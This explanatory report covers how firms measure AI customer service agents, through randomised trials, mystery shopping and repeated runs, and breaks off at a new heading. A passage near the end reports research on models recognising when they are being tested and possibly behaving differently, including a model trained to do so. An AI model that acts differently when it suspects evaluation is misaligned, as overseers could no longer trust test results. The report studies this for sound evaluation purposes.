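In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*. The employees' union, the Finance Sector Union, replied that calls were rising. The bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones, according to the union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*. The union took the bank to Australia's workplace tribunal, and in August the bank reversed the decision.

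The bank admitted a narrower error than some reports suggest. In a statement quoted in HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*, it said that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs were not redundant. It also apologised to the employees. The quoted statement doesn't mention call volumes, but The Market Online reported as fact that calls had increased. That is the union's account, and it may well be right, since the union's members were answering the phones. The dispute over the jobs ended when the bank let the affected employees stay or take voluntary redundancy.

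The two sides' figures may be compatible. If the bank had 40,000 calls a week, demand grew by 5,000 and the bot handled 2,000, employees would get 43,000. They would be busier than before, even though the bot had reduced their calls by 2,000. The 43,000 matters most for staffing, so the bank would have been wrong to cut jobs because of the 2,000 calls the bot handled.

Neither figure measures how well the bot served callers. Calls could fall because customers got answers or because they gave up. They could rise because interest rates changed or because the bot's mistakes made people call again. To tell these causes apart, the bank would have to link each call to the caller's earlier contacts and count how many callers had already spoken to the bot about the same problem.

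## What do randomised comparisons show?

A firm that compares its AI agent with its employees can reach the wrong conclusion, even if it follows every case to its outcome, because the two serve different customers. The agent finishes the easy cases and passes the hard ones to employees, often when the customer is already annoyed. In a randomised comparison, chance decides who gets the agent, so the groups start out alike.

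### A worse agent with a better average

Suppose the invented retailer sorts its 100,000 monthly conversations into easy and hard ones. The AI agent finishes 70,000, and employees finish the other 30,000.

| Kind of case | Finished by the agent | Solved by the agent | Finished by employees | Solved by employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60,000 | 48,000 (80%) | 5,000 | 4,500 (90%) |
| Hard | 10,000 | 2,000 (20%) | 25,000 | 15,000 (60%) |
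| All | 70,000 | 50,000 (71%) | 30,000 | 19,500 (65%) |

Employees do better on easy cases and much better on hard ones, yet the agent solves a higher share of its cases overall. This is because 86% of the agent's cases are easy, compared with 17% of the employees' cases. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. If each side received the whole month's mix and kept its current success rates on easy and hard cases, employees would solve 79.5% of cases and the agent 59%.

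The retailer could compare cases of similar difficulty, but only if its labels capture what makes a case hard. Two cases may both be labelled "late refund" when one customer only wants a date and the other has already had two promises broken. If the agent tends to hand customers like the second to employees, the employees' late-refund cases will be harder than the agent's.

*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect at a Chinese online lender. AI callers phoned some late borrowers until human callers took over on the sixth day after the due date. When the lender improved its AI between August and October 2021, the AI collected about 3 percentage points more of the overdue money by day five. Human callers then collected about 3 points less on day six because the remaining borrowers were harder to persuade, and the total hardly changed. A manager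 who looked only at the human callers' results might have thought the callers were getting worse.

### Counting customers where they started

To avoid this error, the retailer could pick 10,000 customers and randomly send half to the agent and half straight to an employee. Hard cases and angry customers would then be about equally common in both groups. Customers who come back should stay in the same group. Otherwise, someone the agent failed to help could return and be counted as a new customer in the employees' group.

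Some customers in the agent's group will end up with an employee. The retailer should still count them in the agent's group, because passing them on is part of how the agent served them. Medical researchers call this an intention-to-treat analysis. The table below applies the retailer's success rates to the two groups and shows the results under other ways of counting.

| How the retailer counts | Solved in the agent's group | Solved in the employees' group | Gap |
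|---|---|---|---|
| By original assignment | 3,475 of 5,000 (69.5%) | 3,975 of 5,000 (79.5%) | 10.0 points |
| Leaving out escalated customers | 2,500 of 3,500 (71.4%) | 3,975 of 5,000 (79.5%) | 8.1 points |
| By who finished the case | 2,500 of 3,500 (71.4%) | 4,950 of 6,500 (76.2%) | 4.7 points |

Counting cases by who finished them moves the agent's 1,500 hardest cases into the employees' results, which brings back the error that randomisation was meant to remove. The correct gap of 10 points is the effect of sending customers to the agent first with employees as a backup, not the effect of the agent working alone. Chance could move the gap by about 1.7 points either way, or by more than 5 points if each group had only 500 customers.

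Randomisation makes the groups comparable, but it doesn't improve the measure of success. Suppose the retailer counts a problem as solved whenever the customer says it is. The 400 customers in the agent's group who believe a wrong answer would then count as successes, raising that group's result to 77.5%. If employees gave no wrong answers, the gap between the groups would shrink from 10 points to 2.

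Counting by original assignment also matters for measuring lasting effects. Each month, the Chinese lender took a random 10% of its larger newly overdue debts. AI callers handled half of these for the first four days of calls before people took over, and human callers handled the other half throughout. Choi and colleagues followed borrowers who were late for the second time for a year, counting them in their original groups. By day five, the AI group had repaid 12 percentage points less of the overdue money. Human callers closed most of that gap within days, but 0.7 points remained after a year. Borrowers in the AI group were also 2.3 points more likely to miss their next monthly payment, which 60% of the other group missed.

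Attributing all results after day five to human callers would have hidden the AI's part in this loss. But the experiment isn't a good guide to current agents. The AI caller sorted borrowers' replies into seven prepared categories and spoke in an obviously synthetic voice. Human callers also phoned 29% more often on the first day, though the researchers estimate that this accounts for only part of the gap. And debt collectors try to get people to do something they would rather not do, whereas most customers who contact a support agent want its help.

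A long follow-up requires a group that continues without the AI. Alibaba gave its AI assistant to every employee the day after the four-week trial that Ni and colleagues studied, so the groups could not be compared for longer.

### Effects on customers who never meet the agent

An AI agent can change the service for customers it never talks to. Employees may have more time for them if the agent handles simple questions, or less patience if it passes on many angry customers. A firm that randomises customers can miss this effect if the same employees serve both groups, because it affects both. The firm can detect it by randomising employees or whole teams instead, and by measuring all of their work.

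Alibaba ran a randomised comparison on Taobao, where an AI agent began dealing directly with customers in May 2024. According to Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, the experiment ran for 17 days that August with 647 randomly selected workers. 302 of them supervised the agent alongside their other chats, and 345 handled every chat themselves. The data cover 680,676 chats, including chats from the two weeks before the experiment, so the researchers could compare how each group's results changed.

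Fewer than 10% of chats were eligible for the agent (5.8% in the researchers' data). The agent identified the problem, asked follow-up questions and applied a standard procedure. A worker watched and could take over at any time. Monitoring software also transferred the chat if the request was beyond the agent's abilities or the customer seemed frustrated. The experiment therefore tested a supervised agent on a small and fairly routine part of the work.

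The researchers reported that, in eligible chats, duration fell by 16.8% and the average rating by 0.412 points on a five-point scale. Across all chats, 43% of customers came back about the same issue within seven days. The researchers estimated that this share rose by 2.3 percentage points in eligible chats, but the margin of error was about 3 points either way, so they could not detect a change. When they analysed the data by hour instead of by day, the estimated rise was 2.5 points and statistically significant. The lack of a detectable change in the daily analysis is therefore only weak evidence that the agent had no effect on repeat contacts, and the agent may well have caused a few more.

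For workers who supervised the agent, ratings in their remaining chats rose by 0.091 points, and those chats became slightly shorter. These workers switched to other chats less often while serving a customer, which may explain the higher ratings.

The gain is small but applies to 94% of the chats. Weighting the two changes by the number of chats gives a rise of about 0.06 points overall, despite the large drop in the agent's own chats. The paper's direct estimate for all chats was similar, at 0.055 points, but too uncertain to rule out chance. A study of only the agent's own chats would have found the drop but missed the gain in the other chats.

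### Where the ratings fell

The researchers then grouped the agent's chats by how they ended and compared each group with similar chats that workers had handled without the agent. They estimated changes in the logarithm of duration and reported these directly as percentages, which is accurate only for small changes. When converted, the overall fall in duration is 15.5% rather than 16.8%, and the fall for chats that the agent finished alone is about 48% rather than 64.6%. The table uses the converted figures for duration.

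| What happened in the chat | Share of the agent's chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software escalated a request beyond the agent's abilities | 44.1% | +21% | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Software escalated a frustrated customer | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.928 |
| A worker chose to take over | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.524 |
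| The agent finished alone | 35.0% | −48% | No detectable change | −0.858 |

When each group's change in ratings is weighted by its share of chats, about two-thirds of the total drop comes from chats that the AI agent finished without help. Frustrated customers account for less than a fifth, because there were few of them. But Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu, one of the researchers, told Tuck School of Business that the key finding concerns these customers, whom employees may be unable to win back after the AI has failed.

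Lu and her colleagues also found that workers put less effort into chats with frustrated customers. Workers sent an average of 8.9 messages after taking over these chats, compared with 10.0 after a technical escalation. The researchers suggest learned helplessness as the reason, meaning that workers stop trying because they expect to fail. But the software tended to flag frustration late in a chat, so there may have been less left to discuss.

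All the results in the table are less reliable than the overall comparison. Alibaba assigned workers at random, but whether a chat was escalated depended on what happened during it. The researchers tried to correct for this by matching chats on what was known at the start, such as the topic, the customer's history and the tone of the first message, but they could not match on which customers would later lose patience.

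This probably makes the result for frustrated customers look worse than it is. Everyone in that group became frustrated, but many of the customers they were matched with may have stayed calm. Some of the frustrated customers would have been just as unhappy if a person had served them from the start.

The bias is probably in the opposite direction for chats that the agent finished alone, because the software and the workers had already removed many of the difficult ones. Ratings still fell by 0.858 points, so difficult cases are unlikely to explain the drop. The same bias makes the result on repeat contacts less reassuring. If these chats were easier than the ones they were matched with, they should have led to fewer repeat contacts, but the researchers detected no fall.

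### Style, or customers giving up?

The researchers suggest that customers disliked how the agent communicated, since they rated it lower but were no more likely to contact customer service again. An agent that follows a standard procedure could well solve a problem and still seem cold. Ni and colleagues' trial makes this plausible, because the AI assistant they tested improved ratings without changing repeat contacts.

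But some customers may have given up instead of coming back, which could keep the repeat-contact rate the same even if the agent solved fewer problems. Suppose employees solve 50% of problems, and 10% of customers whose problems are solved come back, along with 76% of the others. The repeat-contact rate is 43%. Now suppose the agent solves only 40% of problems, and 10% of customers whose problems are solved still come back, but only 65% of the others do. The rate is still 43%. These numbers are invented, but they are consistent with lower ratings and an unchanged repeat-contact rate.

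Alibaba could find out which explanation is right by following up with a random sample of customers from both groups, or by checking its refund and payment records. If the agent solved as many problems as employees did, changing its manner might restore the ratings. If it solved fewer, a warmer manner could raise the ratings without making customers any better off.

The experiment tested a system from August 2024, and language models have improved greatly since then. Tuck School of Business quotes Lu as saying that the systems are improving but that "we are far from being able to automate customer service completely". The experiment can't show whether this is true in 2026, because the agent used much older technology and handled only a small share of chats.

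### Customers who know that it is AI

Ratings may also fall because customers realise they are talking to a machine. The classic experiment on this predates agents built on language models. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Frontiers*, studied more than 6,200 customers who were randomly assigned to receive a sales call from a chatbot or a person. When the chatbot didn't disclose that it was a chatbot, it sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it did so before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. Customers became curt and thought the chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

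The calls were highly structured, and people have since become used to talking with AI, so the drop may be much smaller today. Luo and colleagues found that customers with previous experience of AI reacted less strongly. Readers of a trial still need to know what customers were told. A trial that hides the AI measures how well it does the job, while disclosure adds people's reactions to AI to the result, so a firm that will tell its customers they are dealing with AI needs a trial that does the same.

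Disclosure might help explain why two studies of debt collection had different results. *Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations* reports two randomised experiments in which undisclosed AI collected 49% to 94% more than people when the emotion it displayed suited the situation. Choi and colleagues studied AI callers that were easy to recognise as machines, and these collected less than people. The firms and the AI systems also differed, so disclosure may not be the reason.

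A firm can also randomise how it discloses the AI. *Justification for AI Use* (Grabe and Lübke, 2025) describes a registered trial in which an AI agent phones 8,000 customers of a technology company to arrange appointments. Half the customers also hear why an AI is calling, for instance that it can offer an earlier appointment. The main outcome is whether the customer books an appointment.

The registration states that a digital coin flip assigns each customer to a group, but also that everyone due for a call on the same day is in the same group. These descriptions conflict, and if the second is right, the trial has at most 26 independent assignments, one for each day, rather than 8,000. A few days when customers were unusually busy could then be mistaken for an effect of the extra sentence. The registration lists no results.

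### Trials of newer agents

Results from other kinds of work suggest that newer agents can do about as well as people in live conversation. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with an AI voice agent or a human recruiter. Human recruiters then evaluated the interviews and decided whom to hire. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer. This result may not carry over to customer service, because an interviewer gathers information but doesn't have to solve a problem for the applicant.

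*Boundaries of Generative AI Capabilities in Multi-tasking Environments* (Wu, 2026) describes a planned trial closer to customer service, which compares an AI agent with human workers at a customer service company. The trial was due to finish on 31 October 2026. Hired students play customers and follow cards that set out what they need. An algorithm balances the tasks and the students between the agent and the workers, which removes the usual difference in case mix. Nobody tells the students whether they are talking to a person or to AI.

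The plan is for the agent to handle 654 enquiries and people to handle 574, but the registration has no results. It gives the main outcome only as "the agent performance in customer service", which leaves the researchers free to choose a measure after seeing the data. The students also have no money or parcel of their own at stake, and because the AI is concealed, the trial won't show how customers react when they know about it.

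*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a trial of Javo, a recent AI agent whose job is to sell rather than solve problems. The trial ran on 100 websites from 1 May to 30 September 2026 and randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to Javo, a general-purpose AI agent with the same interface, or no agent. On 20 sites with staffed chat, another group could talk to a person. Revenue per visitor was 10.0% higher with Javo than with no agent (95% confidence interval 5.1% to 14.9%), counting everyone assigned to Javo, including the 92% who never started a conversation with it.

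The group without an agent is the most useful part of the design for customer service. A retailer could give some customers only its help pages and ordinary contact form, and check how many solved their problem. If most of them did, most of the agent's resolutions would have happened without it. *Generative AI and Firm Productivity* (2026) used a similar comparison in online retail and, as Tannenbaum reports it, found that a chatbot raised sales by 16.3% compared with no service.

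Javo's results need independent confirmation because Tannenbaum is the founder and chief executive of the company that runs it. The paper claims no independent statistical review and no registration, yet an appendix lists deviations from a "Registered Plan". Revenue per visitor was 16.9% higher with Javo than with the general-purpose agent, but only 10.0% higher than with no agent. This implies that the general-purpose agent lowered revenue per visitor by about 6%, even though only 8% of visitors used it.

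The comparison with human sales staff uses a non-inferiority test, which checks that a new option isn't worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. Tannenbaum's plan sets the margin for sales at 10%, but the results use 7%. The confidence interval runs from 5.0% worse than the staff to 6.0% better, so Javo passes with either margin, but the inconsistency casts doubt on how closely the analysis followed the plan.

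That comparison also includes only visitors who started a chat. About 8% did so with Javo across all sites and 5.8% with human staff, so the two groups may have contained different kinds of buyers. The comparison between Javo and the general-purpose agent doesn't have this problem, because visitors saw the same opening screen and decided whether to write before either model replied.

The paper's dates are also inconsistent. Its method counts refunds until 30 days after the trial ended, which would be 30 October 2026, but Tannenbaum posted the paper on 20 October, so the reported revenue can't account for the last ten days of refunds. Those days are missing for every group, so they may not change the comparison much.

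## What can mystery shoppers find out about an AI agent?

Even a well-run trial will miss wrong answers if it relies on what customers say. A mystery shopper can spot these because they know the right answer before the conversation starts. Companies first used mystery shopping in the 1940s to check how shop staff handled money, according to *Demystifying Mystery Shopping* (Jones and Firth), a guide from Ipsos, a research company that sells the service. *Mystery Shopping as a Strategic Management Practice in Multi-Site Firms* (Block, Friebel and colleagues, 2022) cites an industry estimate that firms spent about $2 billion on mystery-shopping agencies in 2016.

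### Preparing and scoring a test

*The Reliability of Mystery Shopping Reports* (Duurland, 2017) describes a standard design for mystery shopping. The firm sets its goals, looks for points where the service could fail, and turns these into a checklist. It then sends in the shoppers and gives managers the results soon afterwards. A test of an AI agent can follow the same steps.

The invented retailer could start by reading a random sample of real conversations to see what problems customers bring. It can add rare cases where a mistake would be serious, but it should report those results separately because they would distort the overall score.

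For each problem, someone writes a script for the shopper. In one script, a customer wants to return shoes bought 40 days ago. The script includes the order number, the details to reveal only if the agent asks, and what to say if the agent refuses. Someone who knows the returns policy also writes down the correct outcome, which here is a full refund to the original card, since the shop accepts returns for 60 days. They should do this before anyone sees the agent's answer, because a fluent wrong answer can be persuasive.

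The shopper needs an account with a real order for a pair of shoes, so the retailer has to place that order 40 days before the test. The shopper then contacts the agent through the same channel other customers use and tells the story in their own words.

Afterwards, a scorer checks facts that two people reading the transcript would agree on, such as whether the agent stated the 60-day limit and whether it asked for confirmation before entering the return. "Was the agent helpful?" is a poor question for the scorer. Jones and Firth say that mystery shopping should assess how staff deliver a service, and that surveys of real customers should ask how people feel about it. Once the refund is due, the retailer checks its payment records to see whether the money went out.

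If the scripts matched the real mix of problems, the agent would give a wrong answer that a customer would believe in about 32 of 400 tests. Neither the satisfaction survey nor the containment rate would reveal these errors.

Shoppers are much less useful for finding out how many customers give up. A paid shopper keeps going for as long as the script requires, while a real customer might leave after the second unhelpful reply. If the retailer tells shoppers to stop after two failed attempts, the number of abandoned tests will depend on that rule.

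### Shoppers' mistakes and opinions

In *The role of mystery shopping in the measurement of service performance*, Wilson (1998) studied the views of UK managers who commissioned mystery shopping and of the agencies that supplied it. Organisations rarely combined the results with other service measures, which would make shoppers' mistakes harder to notice.

In a physical shop, mystery shoppers usually have to memorise the checklist and fill it in later. Morrison, Colman and Preston (1997), in *Mystery customer research*, warned that this leaves room for errors in what shoppers notice, store and recall. Duurland tested shoppers' accuracy by sending 94 students to a university service desk where the employees were following a script. The students thought they were evaluating the desk. Each student had to note six facts, such as how many bells stood on the desk. Students who said they had enough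 time got 71% right, compared with 48% for those who didn't. Waiting up to a day before filling in the questionnaire made no detectable difference.

About half the students met an employee who pretended not to know the answer to their question. They rated that employee 3.66 out of 5 on average for friendliness, neatness and organisation, compared with 4.43 from students who met a knowledgeable employee. Duurland attributes this to a halo effect, in which one strong impression influences other judgements. Some of the difference may be fair, since an employee who can't find the right information does seem less organised. Ratings of the room did not differ detectably between the two groups.

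Duurland also calculated that if each shopper reports a fact correctly 71% of the time, the majority of nine shoppers will be right 91% of the time. This assumes that shoppers make mistakes independently, but if a sign is hard to see, most of the nine may miss it.

A chat with an AI agent leaves a transcript, so mystery shoppers don't have to remember what the agent said. But their opinions of the service still vary from person to person. *Assessing the impact of mystery client traits on service evaluation* (Brito and Rambocas, 2016) analysed 355 evaluations of computer and electronics shops by 144 mystery shoppers. Shoppers with a strong interest in the products were more critical of how staff demonstrated them and listened to customers. Better instructions may not remove such differences, as *We've shopped before* (Porter and Heyman, 2018), an exploratory study, suggests that even large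 changes to the instructions may have little effect on what shoppers report. In *Mystery Shoppers*, Douglas's survey of 85 UK mystery shoppers, 52% said they were sometimes unsure what to include.

### Do shoppers agree with customers?

Researchers at the University of Groningen compared how mystery callers and real customers rated a call centre. According to the abstract of *Mystery callers* (2014), the two groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction or gratitude, but did differ on a third measure. The research agency IntoTheMinds identifies this measure as willingness to recommend the company, which mystery callers rated about half a point lower. IntoTheMinds agrees with the abstract on satisfaction but reports a significant difference in gratitude. Mystery callers who were customers of the company also judged it differently from those who were not, so a firm that changes its panel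 of callers may change its score.

Mystery shoppers can give similar scores to customers on average and still not be able to tell which branches customers prefer. *Do Mystery Shoppers Really Predict Customer Satisfaction and Sales Performance?* (Blessing and Natter, 2019) found no substantial correlation between mystery shoppers' assessments and customers' assessments in data from three retail chains. Sales were related to customer satisfaction but not to the shoppers' assessments.

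Block and colleagues also found little correlation between mystery shopping scores and sales at three retail chains. Scores varied little from branch to branch, and supervisors were much more likely to get bonuses when their branches scored well. The researchers argue that chains use mystery shopping to keep every branch up to a standard that protects the brand. If almost every branch meets that standard, the small differences in score can't predict much. Jones and Firth describe a clothing retailer whose higher-scoring shops did have faster sales growth, but an example chosen by a supplier is weaker evidence than the two studies.

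A mystery-shopping score is therefore a poor substitute for a satisfaction survey. It is more useful for checking whether a service follows its own rules, which customers often don't know.

According to Duurland, Finn and Kayandé found in a 1999 study that individual mystery shoppers provided better data than customers did, but that a firm needed at least 40 visits to an outlet to judge its service in general. The average number of visits was 3.5. A chain with 100 branches would need 4,000 visits, which would cost €100,000 to €200,000 at the €25 to €50 per visit that Block and colleagues' three chains paid. A retailer that uses a single AI agent to serve every customer doesn't need a separate sample from each branch, but it still needs to test the agent on many kinds of problem.

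### When the same request gets different answers

Testers can send an AI agent the same request hundreds of times at little cost. They often need to, because the agent may answer correctly in the morning and wrongly in the afternoon. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this by running each task several times and calculating the share of successes, *p*. They then average the following score across all tasks:

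**Consistency for one task = (2*p* − 1)²**

If the retailer's agent handles the return of the shoes correctly in all ten runs, *p* is 1 and its consistency score is also 1. With nine correct runs the score is 0.64, and with five it is 0. An agent that fails all ten runs also scores 1, so a firm has to read this score alongside the success rate. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models and found that large gains in ability had brought only small improvements in reliability, a broader measure that includes consistency.

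Newer models can still be inconsistent. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports tests in which AI agents attempted 507 business tasks 20 times each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.3% of its attempts, but completed only 46.9% of the tasks in all 20 attempts. Kimi-K3 completed 93.9% of the tasks at least once, but only 17.6% all 20 times. A tester who tried each task once would have learned the average success rate, but not which tasks the agent could do reliably.

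The variation may come from a minority of tasks. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), scores on the typical task hardly changed between runs, yet of 24 tasks that passed at least once, only 12 passed every time. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends extra runs where results vary or mistakes would be more serious. The retailer could run every script three times and then rerun those with mixed results. It should average the runs of each script before averaging across scripts, or the scripts with extra runs would count for more.

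Any result also applies only to the version of the agent that the shoppers tested. A week later, the retailer might rewrite the agent's instructions, or the agent's supplier might replace the underlying language model. Running the same scripts again is a good way to detect the effect of such a change, because the problems are equally hard both times. But if developers see the failed scripts and fix only those cases, the score will rise faster than the quality of the service. The retailer can guard against this by adding new scripts each time and keeping some hidden from the developers.

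### How many scripts a test needs

Repeated runs of the same script can make a result look more precise than it is. Suppose the retailer runs 400 different scripts once each and the agent fails 10% of them. The usual margin of error, which covers the true rate in 95% of samples, is 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 400), or about 3 percentage points either way. This formula assumes that the 400 results are independent and that the scripts are a random sample of the problems the retailer wants to judge.

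Now suppose the retailer writes only 40 scripts and runs each ten times. It still has 400 results, but runs of the same script tend to succeed or fail together. If the correlation between them is 0.5 and one run of a script fails, another run of that script has a 55% chance of failing, compared with 10% for a run of a script picked at random.

With *m* runs per script and a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of:

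**1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ***

Here the factor is 1 + 9 × 0.5, or 5.5. The 400 results give only about as much precision as 73 independent ones, and the margin of error widens to about 7 points.

| Scripts | Runs of each | Total tests | Margin of error for a 10% failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 400 | ±2.9 points |
| 200 | 2 | 400 | ±3.6 points |
| 40 | 10 | 400 | ±6.9 points |
| 40 | 100 | 4,000 | ±6.6 points |

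Running each of the 40 scripts ten times instead of once barely improves the retailer's estimate of how often the agent fails on customers' problems in general, because the retailer has still tested only 40 problems. The extra runs do improve its estimate of how often the agent fails on those 40 scripts, giving a margin of error of about 2 percentage points.

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. *One Success Isn't Reliability* reports a success rate of 46.3% for GPT-5.2, with a margin of error of about 3.2 points that allows for the repeated runs. If all 10,140 runs had been independent, the margin would have been about 1 point. The difference implies a correlation of almost exactly 0.5.

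### Changing only the customer

Mystery shoppers can also test whether an agent treats customers equally. In a matched-pair test, two shoppers bring the same problem and differ in only one respect, such as their name, language or manner. Douglas cites research in which department stores tended to serve men before women. Shoppers are hard to match in a physical shop, because a man and a woman also differ in clothes, voice and confidence. In a text chat, the retailer can send identical messages from two accounts that differ only in the customer's name.

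Suppose it does this with 400 scripts, using the names Emma Clark and Fatima Khan. The agent solves the problem for both customers in 300 pairs, for neither in 40, for only Emma in 40 and for only Fatima in 20. It has solved 85% of Emma's problems and 80% of Fatima's, a gap of 5 points with a margin of error of about 4 points.

If the name made no difference, the 60 pairs with different outcomes should split roughly 30 to 30, and a split at least as uneven as 40 to 20 would happen by chance only slightly more than 1% of the time. A single pair proves very little, because the agent might also have given Emma two different answers if she had asked twice.

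The retailer can test the effect of a customer's manner by giving one customer a curt message and the other a polite one with the same facts. To test the effect of language, it needs a translator to check that both versions contain the same information. It can also change only the wording, as in Rabanser and colleagues' example of a customer who writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". They compare success rates before and after such changes.

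A matched pair isolates one difference, but real customers often differ in several ways at once. In a study where participants wrote in their own words, Seshadri and colleagues found that an agent did worse with speakers of African American Vernacular English. A test that changed only the name on the account could have missed that gap.

### Test accounts and suspicious models

A test account may differ from a real customer's. It may have no earlier orders, share a delivery address with 40 other accounts, or trigger a fraud check that blocks a refund. The shopper might then blame the agent for a failure that ordinary customers would not see. An account with special permissions could cause the opposite error by letting through a refund that would fail for anyone else. One solution is to recruit ordinary customers to use their own accounts.

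The language model might also recognise the test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts of AI systems at work and asked whether each transcript came from a test or from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation, and each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones.

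These scores probably overstate how often an agent would spot a mystery shopper. Li and colleagues asked the models directly whether each transcript was a test, and chose the questions that drew out each model's best performance. They did not measure whether models consider this unprompted or act on it. Many of the test transcripts were also short, quiz-like exchanges, which are easier to recognise than a mystery shopper asking about a pair of shoes.

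The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises an experiment in which researchers trained a model to do this, so the effect is possible. It also cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, who found that when reasoning models say they are being tested, this has little effect on what they do. Li and colleagues note that a model might behave better because it is being tested, or worse because it concludes that its actions have no real consequences.

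If an agent suspects that it is being tested, the cause of its suspicion also matters. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the test setting. If a customer's problem is so odd that it looks invented, real customers with the same problem will arouse the same suspicion, so the test still represents their experience. But if the agent becomes suspicious because the account's email address contains the word "test", it may behave differently with real customers.

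A firm that can see its agent's written reasoning could check whether the agent mentions being tested more often with mystery shoppers than with real customers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares safety tests with real use in this way, and found similar rates except in tests of attempts to get round the model's safeguards. A low rate is only partly reassuring, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. The firm could also mix the shoppers' transcripts with real ones and ask employees to pick out the fakes, much as *Evaluating Customer Simulators* (2026) uses blind comparisons to judge customers played by AI.

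### An audit of 24 Malaysian chatbots

Outsiders can run these tests without a firm's help. In 2026 the consultancy Entermind published an audit of 24 customer service chatbots in Malaysia. According to The Star's *Study highlights shortcomings in M’sian chatbots*, Entermind gave each chatbot 26 yes-or-no tests in five categories: comprehension, access, experience, functional capability and safeguards. It weighted the categories and combined them into a score out of 100%.

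The average score was 49.5%, and 11 chatbots scored below 40%. Six did nothing except greet customers and pass them to an employee, and only three could complete a transaction within the chat. Only 23% understood negation, which matters when a customer writes "I don't want to cancel". Two-thirds failed to understand Malay, Manglish (Malaysia's colloquial English) or both. Online retailers' chatbots did best, averaging 60.9%, while those in financial services averaged 38.3%.

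The individual findings are more informative than the overall score. Someone else could check whether a chatbot understands Malay, and a bank could act on the answer. The overall score is an average that depends on which tests Entermind chose and how it weighted them. A chatbot that immediately connects customers to a helpful employee would do badly on functional capability, even if those customers were well served. The tests The Star describes measured what the chatbots could do, not what users expected of them, although the article presents the results as evidence that chatbots don't meet users' expectations.

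Some of the percentages also leave out part of the sample. The 23% for negation can't be a share of all 24 chatbots, because five would be 21% and six would be 25%. Entermind advises companies on data and AI, so it has a commercial interest in finding that their chatbots need improvement. The findings may still be right, but they would be easier to trust if an independent group repeated the study with published scripts.

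Public auditors can use similar methods, as TIGTA did when it typed its own search terms into the IRS's chatbot. Regulators and the firms they supervise already use mystery shopping to check human staff. Jones and Firth describe shoppers aged 18 to 24 who try to buy age-restricted products to test whether a company's employees check their age. The same approach would also work for checking whether an AI agent gives customers the required information before selling them a loan.

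### Chosen problems and real ones

The biggest limit of mystery shopping is that shoppers bring problems someone chose for them. At the retailer, the agent solves 80% of the easy cases it finishes and 20% of the hard ones. Shoppers would report a success rate of 50% if half of their finished cases were easy, and 80% if all of them were. The true rate is 71%, because 86% of the cases the agent finishes are easy.

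The retailer can correct for this by weighting the shoppers' results. It classifies a random sample of real conversations and finds that six in seven of the cases the agent finishes are easy, so it weights the easy results by six-sevenths and the hard results by one-seventh. Six-sevenths of 80% plus one-seventh of 20% gives the correct figure, 71%.

Weighting works only if the shoppers' cases resemble the real ones in each category. A script tends to be clearer than a real message because its writer knows what the problem is, whereas a customer may describe the wrong one, leave out the order number or ask about two parcels at once. Basing scripts on real messages, including the confusing ones, reduces this difference but doesn't help with problems that nobody has seen yet, such as those caused by a new product or a courier strike. Conversation records also exclude people who couldn't open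 the chat.

Scott Alhstrand of Gallup similarly objects in *Why Spy?* that a few people posing as customers cannot represent real customers, who care about different things and shop at different times. Gallup sells customer surveys, which compete with mystery shopping, but the objection is sound when applied to shoppers' opinions. It applies less to facts, such as whether the agent quoted the correct returns period, because these don't depend on who reads the transcript.

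### Deception and cost

Mystery shopping deceives the people it tests. Wilson (2001), in *Mystery shopping*, found that employees' acceptance of this deception was critical for them to take the results seriously and for the programme to avoid damaging relations at work. Most of the shoppers in Douglas's survey did not see their work as deception, because staff normally knew that shoppers might visit. Even so, 27% felt guilty about giving negative feedback, and staff had challenged about one in ten.

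With an AI agent, this issue arises only when the agent transfers the shopper to an employee. With the retailer's usual mix of problems, that would happen in about 120 of 400 tests. If each transferred conversation took ten minutes, the tests would use 20 hours of employees' time and lengthen the queue for real customers. The retailer can tell employees about the programme in advance and have most shoppers identify themselves as soon as an employee joins. A few shoppers should continue the test to check whether employees receive the details the customer has already given.

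The tests can have other side effects. If a shopper reports a missing parcel, a courier may search for it or a warehouse may send another. A refund moves real money, and a cancelled order may mean that someone has to put stock back on a shelf. The retailer therefore needs a list of every test account and a person responsible for reversing each action after the scorer has checked whether it happened. It should also remove the tests from its monthly figures and ask the AI agent's supplier not to charge for resolving them.

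## Can AI judges and simulated customers replace people?

Mystery shoppers bring problems that someone chose for them, so a firm that wants to study the problems customers really have can ask people who know its rules to review recorded conversations. This takes skilled people a lot of time, so some firms use language models instead, either as AI judges that score conversations or as simulated customers that test an agent before real customers use it. Both make mistakes, and a firm can find out how often only by comparing them with people.

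### Listening to recorded calls

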